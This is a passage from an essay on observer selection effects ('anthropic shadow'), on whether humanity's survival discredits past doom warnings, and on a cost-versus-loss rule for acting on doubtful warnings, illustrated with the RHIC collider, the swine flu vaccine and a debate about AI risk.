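The idea comes from work on natural disasters. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that we can't infer from our long survival that cosmic catastrophes are rare, because any observer will find that its own species has survived. They suggested that even if such catastrophes typically sterilized a cosmic neighborhood every thousand years, we would still find ourselves in a place that had been spared. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg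 and Bostrom argued that estimates based on the historical record systematically understate the frequency of disasters that would have left no observers.

If that were the whole story, the failure of every past extinction warning would tell us nothing. But surviving is itself evidence. *Against Anthropic Shadow* imagines two guns, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, point it at yourself, pull the trigger and live. The chance that you are holding the safer gun is now:

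0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 0.001) = 99.9%

Someone who insists that survivors learn nothing should be willing to swap guns for a second round. People who swap have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 50% for people who keep the same gun.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, explains where the earlier argument goes wrong. Among worlds that have survived, the record does tend to understate the true rate of deadly events. But a world is also more likely to survive for a long time if that rate is low. In his analysis the two effects cancel, so the observed rate is about the right estimate.

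The record of failed extinction warnings therefore does count, provided that the warnings were separate. Suppose 48 people had each warned of a different danger with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and all 48 were right about the odds. Humanity would have had this chance of getting through:

0.9^48 ≈ 0.6%

Humanity has survived, so most earlier warnings of doom were probably exaggerated. But that is weak evidence about a new kind of danger. Surviving for 200,000 years without advanced AI doesn't show whether humanity can survive with it.

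Ehrlich can't use even the weakened form of the excuse. The hundreds of millions of deaths he predicted for the 1970s would have left more than three billion people alive to see them, so a warning of famine or war can be checked in the ordinary way.

For disasters that kill a large part of humanity, the selection effect is real but modest. *We've Been Fine Before, So We'll Be Fine Again Is a Fallacy* describes a simulation of 100,000 small worlds that suffer random disasters. An average inhabitant who estimated the risks from history badly underestimated the risk of extinction but came fairly close on lesser disasters. When disasters could also do lasting damage to a world's growth, inhabitants put the chance of the worst survivable ones at about half its true value. The simulation is highly simplified, and its results change with its settings. But if a factor of two is roughly right, a 2%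 estimate for a terrible war becomes 4%, a useful correction that does little to vindicate failed predictions of doom.

### When to act on a doubtful warning

A person can think a warning is probably false and still be wise to act on it. The calculations for storms, icy roads and the swine flu vaccine all used the same rule, which compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent:

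act if probability > cost ÷ loss

A warning with a 1 in 50 chance of being true is worth heeding if the harm that precautions would prevent is more than 50 times the burden of taking them. Earlier failures can lower the probability that a new warning is true, but they can't settle whether to act on it, because they aren't evidence of how large the harm or the burden would be.

Not knowing the probability of a disaster is no reason to treat it as zero, though some people appeal to uncertainty to avoid the calculation. The economist Tyler Cowen argued that all the possible futures with advanced AI are distant and speculative, so the risk of disaster should not impress us much more than the others, and "we should take the plunge". In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander replied that he put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 33%, so he expected things to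 turn out fine, but that a good outcome would not justify Cowen's reasoning.

The rule has trouble when the loss is enormous. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York in 2000, physicists calculated that the chance of its destroying the Earth during its ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million. Many people took this figure as reassuring enough. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* proposes asking whether we would be happy to go ahead if the risk were exactly that high. With about six billion people alive, the expected toll would be:

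0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 deaths

Few laboratories would get permission for an experiment that they expected to kill 120 people. The figure of 2 in 100 million was only an upper limit on the risk, which was zero if current physics is correct. But anyone who also counts all the people who might live in future can make the loss as large as they like, so no upper limit above zero would be low enough.

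Alexander admits that multiplying even a 1% chance of disaster by the size of the disaster leaves you very worried, and that for tiny probabilities this turns into Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. He says nobody has a good theory of where to stop. Meanwhile, the costs of precautions add up. Suppose 50 warnings arrive, each needing a precaution that costs 1 unit to prevent a loss of 100. If 2% of the warnings are true, people spend 50 units and save 100 on average. If only 0.2% are true, they spend 50 and save 10 on average.

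History can't easily tell them which case they are in. A run of 48 failures would happen about 38% of the time if the true rate were 2%, and about 91% of the time if it were 0.2%:

0.98^48 ≈ 0.38

0.998^48 ≈ 0.91

The likelihood ratio is only about 2.4, although one policy doubles people's money and the other wastes most of it.

A precaution may also do harm that can't be measured in money. An official who truly believed that hundreds of millions were about to starve could use the rule to justify almost anything, and some officials did justify forced sterilization. People who apply the rule tend to imagine the possible loss vividly but consider only the budget when they estimate what the precaution would cost. They should put the same effort into imagining how a precaution could go wrong, who would be harmed, and what would happen if the warning were false.

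Before arguing about how likely a disaster is, it also helps to look for a cheaper precaution. In 1976, storing the swine flu vaccine would have been one. People can act on many false warnings before they regret it if the precautions are cheap and reversible.
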